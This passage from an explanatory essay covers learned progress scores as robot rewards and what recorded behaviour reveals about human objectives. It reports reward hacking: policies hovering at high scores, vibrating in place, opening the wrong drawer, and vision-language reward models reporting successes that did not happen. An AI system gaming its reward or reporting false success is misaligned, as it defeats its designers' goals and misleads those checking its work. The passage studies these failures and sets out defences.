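where dᵢ is the difference between a frame's place in time and its place when the frames are sorted by score. Now take a "model" that ignores the picture and outputs the frame number. Every dᵢ is zero, so ρ is 1 on every successful clip. It would also be 1 on a film of a blank wall.

A correct score can get a lower ρ than the frame counter. Suppose a microwave door slips once, so that it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 20%, 40% and 100% open in six successive frames. A score that matches the true opening gets a ρ of 0.71, while the frame counter still gets 1. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* avoids this problem by comparing scores with targets that fall during marked errors, instead of with time.

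Trained models have failed to beat a frame counter. *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues, 2023) trained five networks on three collections of videos: sports and other everyday activities, people making breakfast, and gallbladder surgery. It compared them with a counter that predicted the average progress of the training videos at the same frame number. When trained on whole videos, no network had a lower average error than the counter on the first two collections, and only two did slightly better on surgery. Replacing every frame with random noise usually left the error on the first two collections the same or reduced it. Current models are much stronger than those networks, but comparing them with a counter takes almost no computation. Shuffling the frames, as GVL does, also prevents a model from estimating progress by counting them.

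### Calibration, success and the instruction

A score that only rises from 0.01 to 0.05 can have a perfect rank correlation, but a robot set to stop when the score reaches 0.95 would keep going after finishing the task. Calibration tests compare the score with progress that people have marked. Lee and colleagues tested whether this kind of accuracy matters for training. On three simulated tasks, they trained robots with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on held-out attempts and the robots' final performance. However, most of these reward models were versions of a single model at different stages of training. Accuracy is a weaker guide when the models differ in design or training data. For example, DVD's accuracy on its own training task fell as it became more useful as a reward.

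The next test checks whether successes score higher than failures. The usual measure is the chance that a random success outranks a random failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this for Robometer on simulated attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The result was 0.85, which looks good. Most of the failures were easy to recognise, though, because the robot had achieved very little. In the others, it had opened the drawer above the requested one. Against these the figure was only 0.54, barely better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so the overall figure was

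0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

and the many easy failures hid the hard ones.

Testing with wrong instructions can expose this error, but only if the wrong instruction is close to the right one. It is easy to detect that a video of a robot opening a drawer doesn't match the instruction "fold the towel". When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not the specific drawer. Another useful test is to reword an instruction without changing its meaning, which should leave the score unchanged. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language models can fail this test by giving contradictory rewards to the same recording.

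### New cameras, stalls and reversals

A reward model's average error over many robots is a poor predictor of its error on any one of them. On the five-level benchmark that Lee and colleagues built, GPT-5 was off by 0.28 levels on one collection and 1.37 on another. Even RoboReward's larger model, the most accurate overall, was off by 1.39 levels on recordings of a two-armed robot. An engineer should therefore repeat the tests with the robot's own cameras and objects, and again after moving a camera.

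Clips of smooth successes also don't show how a score responds when a robot stops or undoes its work, but the engineer can record a few clips to test this. For example, the engineer can hold the door still for five seconds, push it half closed and open it again. The score should stay level, fall and then recover. Some clips should also hide the evidence needed to judge progress, for example by placing the gripper between the camera and the latch. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model which always returns a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

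The last test is to train a robot, but the engineer must first decide how to turn the score into a reward.

### Why a robot might hover

Suppose two robots practise opening a microwave, and each attempt ends when the door is fully open or after 50 steps. One robot finishes in ten steps, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The other jumps to a score of 0.7 and stays there for all 50 steps. The table gives their undiscounted total rewards.

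| Reward at each step | Hovers at 0.7 | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 35 | 5.5 |
| The score minus 1 | −15 | −4.5 |
| The change in score, starting from 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If the reward is the score itself, the robot that hovers collects more than six times as much reward as the robot that succeeds, because finishing ends the attempt. If every attempt lasted 50 steps, the successful robot would collect another 40 and end with 45.5.

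Subtracting 1 from the score at each step, as Verghese and Atkeson did, makes finishing the better choice, but it also rewards any other way of ending early. A robot that triggers a safety stop after two steps, scoring 0.1 on each, loses only 1.8 in total. Rewarding the change in score avoids both problems in this example.

Robots do find such loopholes. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. In *Dejavu* (2025), the reward was the similarity between the robot's next camera image and an image retrieved from past experience, so the robot could find a similar-looking pose and vibrate in place. The developers switched to rewarding only positive progress and added penalties for idling. Without the penalties, success rates were similar but attempts took noticeably longer.

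However, ignoring negative changes lets a robot collect the reward for a step twice. *TwinBridge* (2026) prevents this by tracking each attempt and rewarding only new events and progress beyond the previous best.

### Which goal the shaping protects

VIP also rewards a change. Let S(o) be minus the learned distance from picture o to the goal picture. Ma and colleagues split the reward for moving from o to o′ into two parts:

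S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)]

The first part is a small fraction of the raw score, and the second is a potential-based shaping term. With γ = 0.98, a move from distance 3 to distance 2 scores −0.04 on the first part and 1.04 on the second, for a total of 1. The shaping term thus provides nearly all the feedback on a single step, but the first part alone determines which behaviour is best.

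Ma and colleagues are right that the shaping preserves the best policy, but that policy is the one that keeps the learned distance smallest, and the formula has no term for the real task. If the learned distance to the goal picture is smaller for a gripper above an unfolded cloth than for a folded cloth, the best policy is to hold the gripper above the unfolded cloth.

Tan and colleagues use much the same algebra to argue against rewarding changes in progress. With discounting, a robot rewarded this way in effect maximises a discounted sum of its progress scores.

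A robot may avoid a risky last move even without discounting. Suppose the door has a score of 0.9 and there is time for one more pull. The pull opens the door fully 80% of the time, and otherwise the door swings back to a score of 0.3. Pulling gives an expected final score of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, so a robot rewarded for changes in score does better by holding still and keeping 0.90. Adding a reward of 1 whenever the door actually opens raises the expected total for pulling to 1.66, while the total for holding still stays 0.90.

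A true success signal also helps when the score ranks the wrong scene highest. If a hand on the handle scores 1.0 and an open door scores 0.9, adding a reward of 1 for success raises the open door's total to 1.9. The signal can come from a sensor on the door or from a person watching. It has to be independent of the score, or both may contain the same mistake.

Success signals are often too rare for a robot to learn from them alone. In a simulated kitchen, robots that practised with VIP's distance reward succeeded 40% of the time overall. Robots that used VIP's image features but were rewarded only for success solved none of the tasks.

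### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

Training a policy on a learned reward tests the reward and the learning method together. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy is built and how people reset the scene. A better policy therefore doesn't prove that the reward is accurate. A control run with the true success signal helps separate these causes.

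Luo and colleagues included such a control when they trained simulated robots on the drawer task. They then tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table. The third column gives attempts that opened the wrong drawer and failed to open the right one.

| Reward during training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
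|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer's reward, the real robot arm opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often as before, although measuring only success would have suggested that the reward worked. RoboReward's larger model caused the same problem in simulation. LIV, which learned from human kitchen videos, also caused it in some runs of a more restricted experiment.

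Such training often penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies each attempt's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.18 for other failures. If each attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, the multipliers would be about 3.6, 3.4 and 1.4. After rescaling, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

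A failure can therefore become more common even if successes score higher, as long as it scores above the attempts it replaces. An engineer can check for this before training by letting the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, having a person label the outcomes, and comparing the average scores. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In a cube-stacking task, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often after training. The error rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

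To compute the corrected reward in the table, the software waits until each simulated attempt ends, puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place, redraws the pictures and scores them again. A robot then earns no reward for opening the wrong drawer. This correction needs a simulator, so it would not help a robot that practises only in a real kitchen.

### SOLE-R1: no reward except the score

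In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random movements using only a learned reward, with no demonstrations, success signal or hand-written reward. At each step, a vision-language model compared recent frames, wrote a short explanation of what had changed and gave a progress score from −100 to 100. The reward was this score, scaled and limited to a fixed range. The team also tried potential-based shaping but found the plain score sufficient. The robots probably had less incentive to hover than in the microwave example, because there was no success signal to end an attempt when the task was done.

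Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, which covered four simulators and a real arm. When GPT-5 supplied the reward, they did so on seven tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on five. Robots trained with rewards from Robometer, RoboReward or ReWiND had almost no success outside one simulator. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer general models may do better. The real-arm results come from a single run per task.

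Schroeder and colleagues also compared each model's progress estimates with the true result. When robots trained with the general models failed, the estimates were often high, which is a sign of reward hacking. When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, the estimates were more often low throughout, so the robots had too little feedback to learn from. In a review of 100 attempts, GPT-5's most common error was reporting a success that had not happened, at 42%. This accounted for 9% for SOLE-R1, whose most common error was missing a brief contact or change, at 34%.

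The training data help explain the difference. The developers inserted random actions into simulated demonstrations and recorded the mistakes and recoveries that followed. When they left out these recordings but kept clips that ran partly backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. Reversed successes therefore don't appear to fully replace failures that a robot actually produces. *Event2Reward* (2026) likewise uses real failed attempts to teach a model about local changes in progress. SOLE-R1's progress training used robot recordings, so its results don't show that a reward learned from video of people could train a robot without any other reward.

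### Defences during practice

One defence is to lower the score in unfamiliar scenes, as PROGRESSOR's push-back does. Robo-Dopamine instead holds back updates when its estimates disagree. Both could miss a robot opening the wrong drawer, because the scene is familiar and the estimates may agree on the wrong answer.

Keeping the robot close to its demonstrations limits how far it can go to exploit a flaw in the learned reward, but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so gentler training only delayed these failures.

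Updating the reward during practice can remove a loophole once the robot has found it. AVID does this by turning pictures wrongly accepted as successes into new examples of failure. The updates depend on someone recognising the mistake, or on a rule such as push-back that may also penalise good behaviour. Any stored rewards also need recalculating, or the robot will keep learning from the old ones.

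Human spot checks are the most direct defence, and they should focus on recent attempts with high scores, where a new loophole will appear. Even if a person watches 20 randomly chosen high-scoring attempts and all are genuine, the true rate of false successes could still be about 14%. Schroeder and colleagues caution that even their more robust reward does not replace physical limits and monitoring on a real robot.

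### Using the score without training on it

Wrongly high scores do more harm the harder an engineer or a training process searches for high-scoring attempts. Suppose 2% of a robot's attempts are failures that a model scores above every success. If an engineer keeps the best-scoring of five attempts, the chance of keeping one of these failures is about 10%. With 100 attempts, it is about 87%. Training a robot over thousands of attempts increases the risk further, because the robot can learn to repeat whatever scored well.

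Filtering recordings is safer for the same reason. A wrongly scored recording may get into the training set, but the robot does not go on to produce more like it. Weighting demonstrations, as in VIP's real-robot trials, is similarly limited to what the demonstrators did. For both uses, the score only has to put recordings in roughly the right order, so a value of 0.7 need not mean that 70% of the work is done.

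A progress score can also help find attempts that have stalled or gone backwards, so that a person can step in and record a correction, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* suggests. For example, the system could alert the person if the score has not reached a new high for ten seconds. False alerts waste the person's time but don't teach the robot anything wrong, unless the engineer later trains it to avoid triggering alerts.

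### An acceptance checklist

1. Compare the model with a frame counter, and check that its scores get worse when noise replaces the pictures.
2. Measure its error on the robot's own cameras and objects, separately for each type of object and each camera position.
3. Compare successes with each kind of failure separately, including the right action on the wrong object.
4. Change the object in the instruction and check that the score falls. Then reword the instruction and check that it does not.
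5. Pause and reverse the task on film. The score should stay level and then fall.
6. Calculate the total reward for finishing, hovering, repeating a step and stopping early. Finishing should earn the most.
7. Score a few hundred attempts by the initial policy. If any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace, correct the reward before training.
8. During practice, measure success independently of the score and keep watching high-scoring attempts. Stop if the score rises and real success does not, or if any kind of failure becomes more common.

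## What recorded behaviour can and cannot reveal about people's objectives

A reward that passes every check on that list measures only whether the microwave is open, not why someone wanted it open or whether they would still want it open if the noise woke a baby.

### A woman takes the stairs

Cameras in an office building record a woman walking past the lift and climbing the stairs to the third floor. The footage clearly shows the end state, but not her reason for going up. She may have a meeting, and later footage might show it. Her overall values, such as how she weighs her health against her comfort, are even harder to infer because they apply to many choices that this footage does not contain.

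Even the choice of the stairs has several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Kind | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the exercise | Wish | Her route on a day when she has already been for a run |
| She wants to avoid a colleague who is waiting for the lift | Wish | Her route when nobody is waiting |
| She thinks the stairs are quicker | Belief | Her route after she has timed both |
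| She wrongly thinks the lift is broken | Belief | Her route after she sees somebody step out of it |
| The lift really is broken | Constraint | Her route once it works |
| Her employer reserves the lift for visitors | Constraint | Her route in another building |

A robot that carries a woman's bag upstairs needs to know only the intended end state, as is true of most household jobs. Her reason for taking the stairs matters when circumstances change. If she sprains an ankle, an assistant that plans her route should usually send her to the lift, but not if she was taking the stairs because the lift is broken.

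### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Songhwai Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the present state. The policy π is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

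where P gives the chance of each next state s′ and V is the value function of π. The reward for being in the lobby is the same whether she turns to the stairs or the lift, so it drops out, and only the value of what follows counts. A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition, because every V is then zero. The clip is therefore consistent with a woman who cares about nothing at all.

Ng and Russell's method picks the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make every policy equally good. But the method is a rule for choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour, and nothing in the footage shows that the chosen reward is the one the person was pursuing.

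People are also less consistent than an optimal policy, and their inconsistency turns out to be informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ sets how random the choices are. They prove that for any value function v there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy:

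f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Suppose the woman takes the stairs on 80% of days and the lift on 20%, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the lobby has a value of 0, and the third floor also has a value of 0 when she arrives by lift, the value of arriving fitter, by the stairs, can still be any number.

| Value of arriving fitter | Reward for the climb | Reward for the lift ride | What it would mean |
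|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | She prefers climbing to riding |
| 2 | −2.02 | −1.61 | She prefers riding, but wants to be fit |

Both rows predict that the person takes the stairs on exactly 80% of days. With 100 states and five actions in each, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy fixes only 400 of them, leaving one free number per state. This free part has the form of potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best behaviour, so an observer cannot detect it from behaviour.

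### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues, who extended the theorem on shaping, also worked out, for different kinds of data, which changes to a reward function would be undetectable even with an unlimited amount.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the choices of a perfectly rational person | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
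| The routes a perfectly rational person actually takes | The same, plus very large changes in places the person never goes |
| All the choices of a person who is rational with some noise | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action if the average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only changes to events that cannot happen |

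The last row assumes a particular kind of noise, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Under that assumption, a woman who chooses the stairs over the lift in 73% of comparisons values them about 1 unit more, and one who chooses them in 88% values them about 2 units more. Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than error-free ones, which would show only which option a person prefers.

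Ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most kinds of data if the aim is to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. It often fails in a new environment. For example, suppose a lift comes at once half the times it is called and after a long wait the other half. A reward of 1 for the quick arrival and 0 for the wait has the same average as the reverse, so both predict the same choices. In a building where the lift always comes at once, they favour opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment behaves differently, the learned reward can take almost any value. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

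A robot that learns from video of one kitchen and then works in another is in this position. Video also contains less information than the data in these theorems, because it records no actions and shows each person for a limited time.

### A perfect planner and a perfectly mistaken one

All of these results assume that people mostly choose what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

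Now compare two women who both take the stairs.

| | Reward for the stairs | Reward for the lift | How she plans | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, reward R | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest total | Stairs |
| Perfectly mistaken planner, reward −R | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest total | Stairs |

The match holds for plans of any length. A plan's total under −R is the negative of its total under R, so the plan with the lowest total under −R always has the highest total under R. The two women therefore behave identically in every building and on every day, and no amount of footage can tell them apart, even though a robot designed to help them should do opposite things for each.

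Scientists usually settle such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns the first woman's program into the second's, so the two are almost equally long.

Simplicity also favours explanations that nobody would accept. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another assigns a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour will generate it when run, so a program for them can hardly be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The two explanations above add only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account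 of a person is longer, because it must also specify each bias and its strength.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, since the designer would need to know that explanation in advance.

A more natural objection, that nobody is perfectly mistaken, is surely true, but it relies on knowledge that the observer brings to the footage. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about everyday life. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with plenty of data, will be enough to infer people's objectives.

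Partial mistakes matter more in practice than perfect ones. If the woman takes the stairs because she wrongly thinks the lift is slow, a model that assumes she is well informed will infer that she likes climbing.

### Inverse planning

The usual reply is to assume that people are roughly rational and then calculate which goal best explains their actions. This is inverse planning, and it uses Bayes' rule:

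P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The same video clip can support different conclusions about a person's objective, depending on whether she had an alternative. Suppose a woman choosing between the stairs and a lift is equally likely to want exercise or speed. If she would take the stairs 90% of the time for exercise and 30% of the time for speed, seeing her take them once raises the probability that she wants exercise from 50% to 75%. If the lift is broken, she takes the stairs whatever she wants, so the probability stays at 50%.

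In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason like this. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths to one goal and predicted the route from a new starting place.

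Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with four models. Three used inverse planning, each with a different definition of a goal, and the fourth treated whatever the dot had last moved towards as its goal. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' judgments.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
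| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Direction of the last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The participants took account of routes that the dot did not use. When the wall was solid, going round it was the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, they rated B as less likely after seeing the dot take the same path round the wall.

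In the first experiment, the simple rule about the last move did almost as well as the best model, and the difference came mainly from a few paths designed to expose the rule's weakness. No single model won all three experiments, so the researcher has to know which kind of goal to look for. The models also assumed that the dot knew the whole maze, which rules out false beliefs such as the one about the broken lift. Most importantly, the correlations measure agreement with human observers. They show that people interpret movement roughly as the models do, but the answers can't be checked because the dots had no real goals.

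Even infants judge how much someone values a goal by the effort spent reaching it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one of them. The infants expected the agent to prefer that one. This inference is sensible when somebody climbs three floors only to reach a meeting. But if they climb partly for exercise, a model that treats the effort as something to avoid will overestimate how much they value the meeting.

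### Watching the same person in different settings

Observing someone in varied settings can help distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well in one setting. In the example with the stairs, the woman either prefers climbing or prefers riding but wants to be fit. Suppose she has already been for a run, so that both routes leave her equally fit. If she prefers climbing, she will still take the stairs 80% of the time. If she climbs only for the fitness, the difference between the two rewards is −2.02 + 1.61 = −0.41, and she will take the stairs about 40% of the time.

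Cao and colleagues prove that if two people have the same reward but live in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, or discount the future at different rates, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. If the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Cao and colleagues assume that the observer already knows how the person plans, including the amount of randomness, and the perfectly mistaken planner violates that assumption. The reward must also stay the same across settings. A woman who has just been running may have tired legs, which would make the climb itself less pleasant, and the comparison would no longer isolate fitness.

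A designer who wants to learn people's objectives should choose different footage from one who wants to teach a task. A thousand clips of a person at the same workbench may be excellent for learning what a finished part looks like, but a few dozen clips of that person working with different tools, deadlines and distances would probably reveal more about their objectives.

### What people leave undisturbed

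People reveal some preferences by what they avoid. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice sends a robot to a door but forgets to mention a vase on the direct route. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she did not care about it.

Their algorithm needs no recording of Alice. It imagines the ways in which she could have brought the room to its present state, and looks for the reward θ that makes that state most probable:

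p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

with the sum over all possible pasts. In small grid worlds, the algorithm worked out that the robot should walk round the vase and that it should not step on a moving toy train. A simpler rule, which penalised any change to the room, led the robot to break the train in order to keep it still. From two apples in a basket, the algorithm also inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, with no instruction at all.

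The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was not evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. When the algorithm did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The result also depends on how long the algorithm assumes Alice has been active. If it assumes too long a time, it becomes more confident that she protects the vase but less confident that she wants apples, since she could have picked many more than two. All the experiments used hand-written features and known rules for how the world changes, which are not available in a real kitchen.

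Video should make this kind of inference easier, because it shows the person stepping round the vase as well as the result. The scores described so far make little use of that evidence. A model trained to predict the time to the goal learns that people reach the door in, say, six seconds. Its training videos contain no broken vases, so it doesn't learn to lower its score for one. If the route through the vase is two seconds shorter, a robot rewarded for reducing the predicted time may earn more reward by taking it. An engineer could compare the filmed route with the one a person would take if only time mattered, and treat the difference as a sign of something the person wants to protect. That would require a model of the alternative routes, including ones that nobody on film has taken.

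### Where ordinary footage misleads

The alternatives a person had are often outside the frame. If a lobby camera points at the stairs, the model may have no information about the lift, and it will then infer nothing about preferences from someone taking the stairs. A model that wrongly assumes there is a working lift will infer too strong a preference for the stairs.

Habit causes a different error. With the earlier probabilities, each trip up the stairs is three times as likely if the woman wants exercise as if she wants speed. Over ten mornings, a model that treats every trip as a fresh decision multiplies these ratios and reaches odds of about 59,000 to 1 that she wants exercise. But she may have decided on her first day and never reconsidered. In that case, the ten trips provide about as much evidence as one, and the odds should be 3 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann warn more generally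 that repeated mistakes lead to wrong conclusions under any method that treats mistakes as random noise.

People also act because somebody pays or asks them to, as with the crowd workers in Something-Something and the factory workers in Egocentric-10K. Such footage can still show what a completed task looks like. The main evidence it gives of what the workers value is that they accepted the work on the terms available, and it does not show what other work they could have taken.

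Footage of a shared room may show people with opposing aims. If one person opens a window every morning and another shuts it, a model that averages their behaviour may infer that the goal is a half-open window, which neither of them wants. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, extends inverse planning to several agents, so that a model can infer whether one is trying to help or obstruct another. This method can identify the conflict over the window, but not who should get their way. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the tasks that differ between people from the conditions they share, such as keeping vases intact. A robot could safely adopt many of the shared conditions while it waits for an instruction about the window.

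### Recent tests with video

Tests of goal inference now use real first-person footage. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark for wearable assistants that combines video with sound, digital information and records of the wearer's past. People chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time, and the best vision-language model did so 84% of the time. When the models had to propose goals themselves, only 55% of their suggestions were relevant. The gap suggests that much of the models' success in choosing goals depends on being given the list, as it does in the maze experiments, where the possible goals had letters on them. Extra sources of information helped when they were relevant and did little harm otherwise.

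*EgoIntent* (2026) covers 3,014 steps from 32 videos of daily life. For each step, a model has to infer what the person is trying to do, why the step matters to the larger procedure, and what the person will do next. The clips stop before the outcome, so a model cannot infer the goal from the result. Showing four models the outcome raised scores for the immediate goal by 7.81 points.

The same four models used temporal context poorly. All of them did best when given only the current step, and adding the previous 15 seconds made three of them significantly worse. Three also did better with a single frame from the edge of the clip than with the whole clip in order. This is a weakness for learning about objectives because the evidence for a purpose is often spread over several actions. Newer models may handle longer context better.

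In *EgoIntent*, "why" means the role of a step in a procedure, such as rinsing rice to cook it. A model could score perfectly without being able to identify why the person is cooking or whether they would rather have ordered a meal. The assistant benchmark comes closer to personal aims, but it also covers only the person's immediate goal, not how they rank their goals.

### Watching and asking

There is a strong case for learning about people's values by observing them. Videos show people making real sacrifices for what they choose, and much of what people care about is so ordinary that they would never think to state it, such as that a cleaner should not break their things. Shah and colleagues point out that a designer has to specify both what a robot should do and the far larger set of things it should not do, and that people's surroundings already reflect most of the latter. Even failed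 attempts can reveal a goal, as they did to the toddlers in Meltzoff's study.

Speech, choices and answers to questions can reveal objectives that video alone cannot. If a lift was broken throughout the recording, even a thousand hours of video will not show whether a woman who takes the stairs likes them. Asking her would probably settle it. Asking her to choose between two imagined routes can also cover places she has never been. Skalse and colleagues find that such comparisons leave much less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. They also prove that when each of two sources resolves something the other cannot, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

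What people say about their objectives also needs interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes. Having a robot rely on an answer means assuming that the person understood the question, knows what they want and is being honest. These assumptions are often more reasonable than assuming that every filmed action was a good choice, but they are still normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

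For a well-defined household task, observation with a few checks may be enough, because the robot needs to know only the end state and roughly what to leave alone. For decisions that depend on a person's priorities, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could use what it has inferred to tell Alice about conflicts and ask her for more information. The footage would then narrow down what it has to ask. For example, if the robot has seen her step round the vase every day, it doesn't need to ask about the vase until it blocks the only way to the door.
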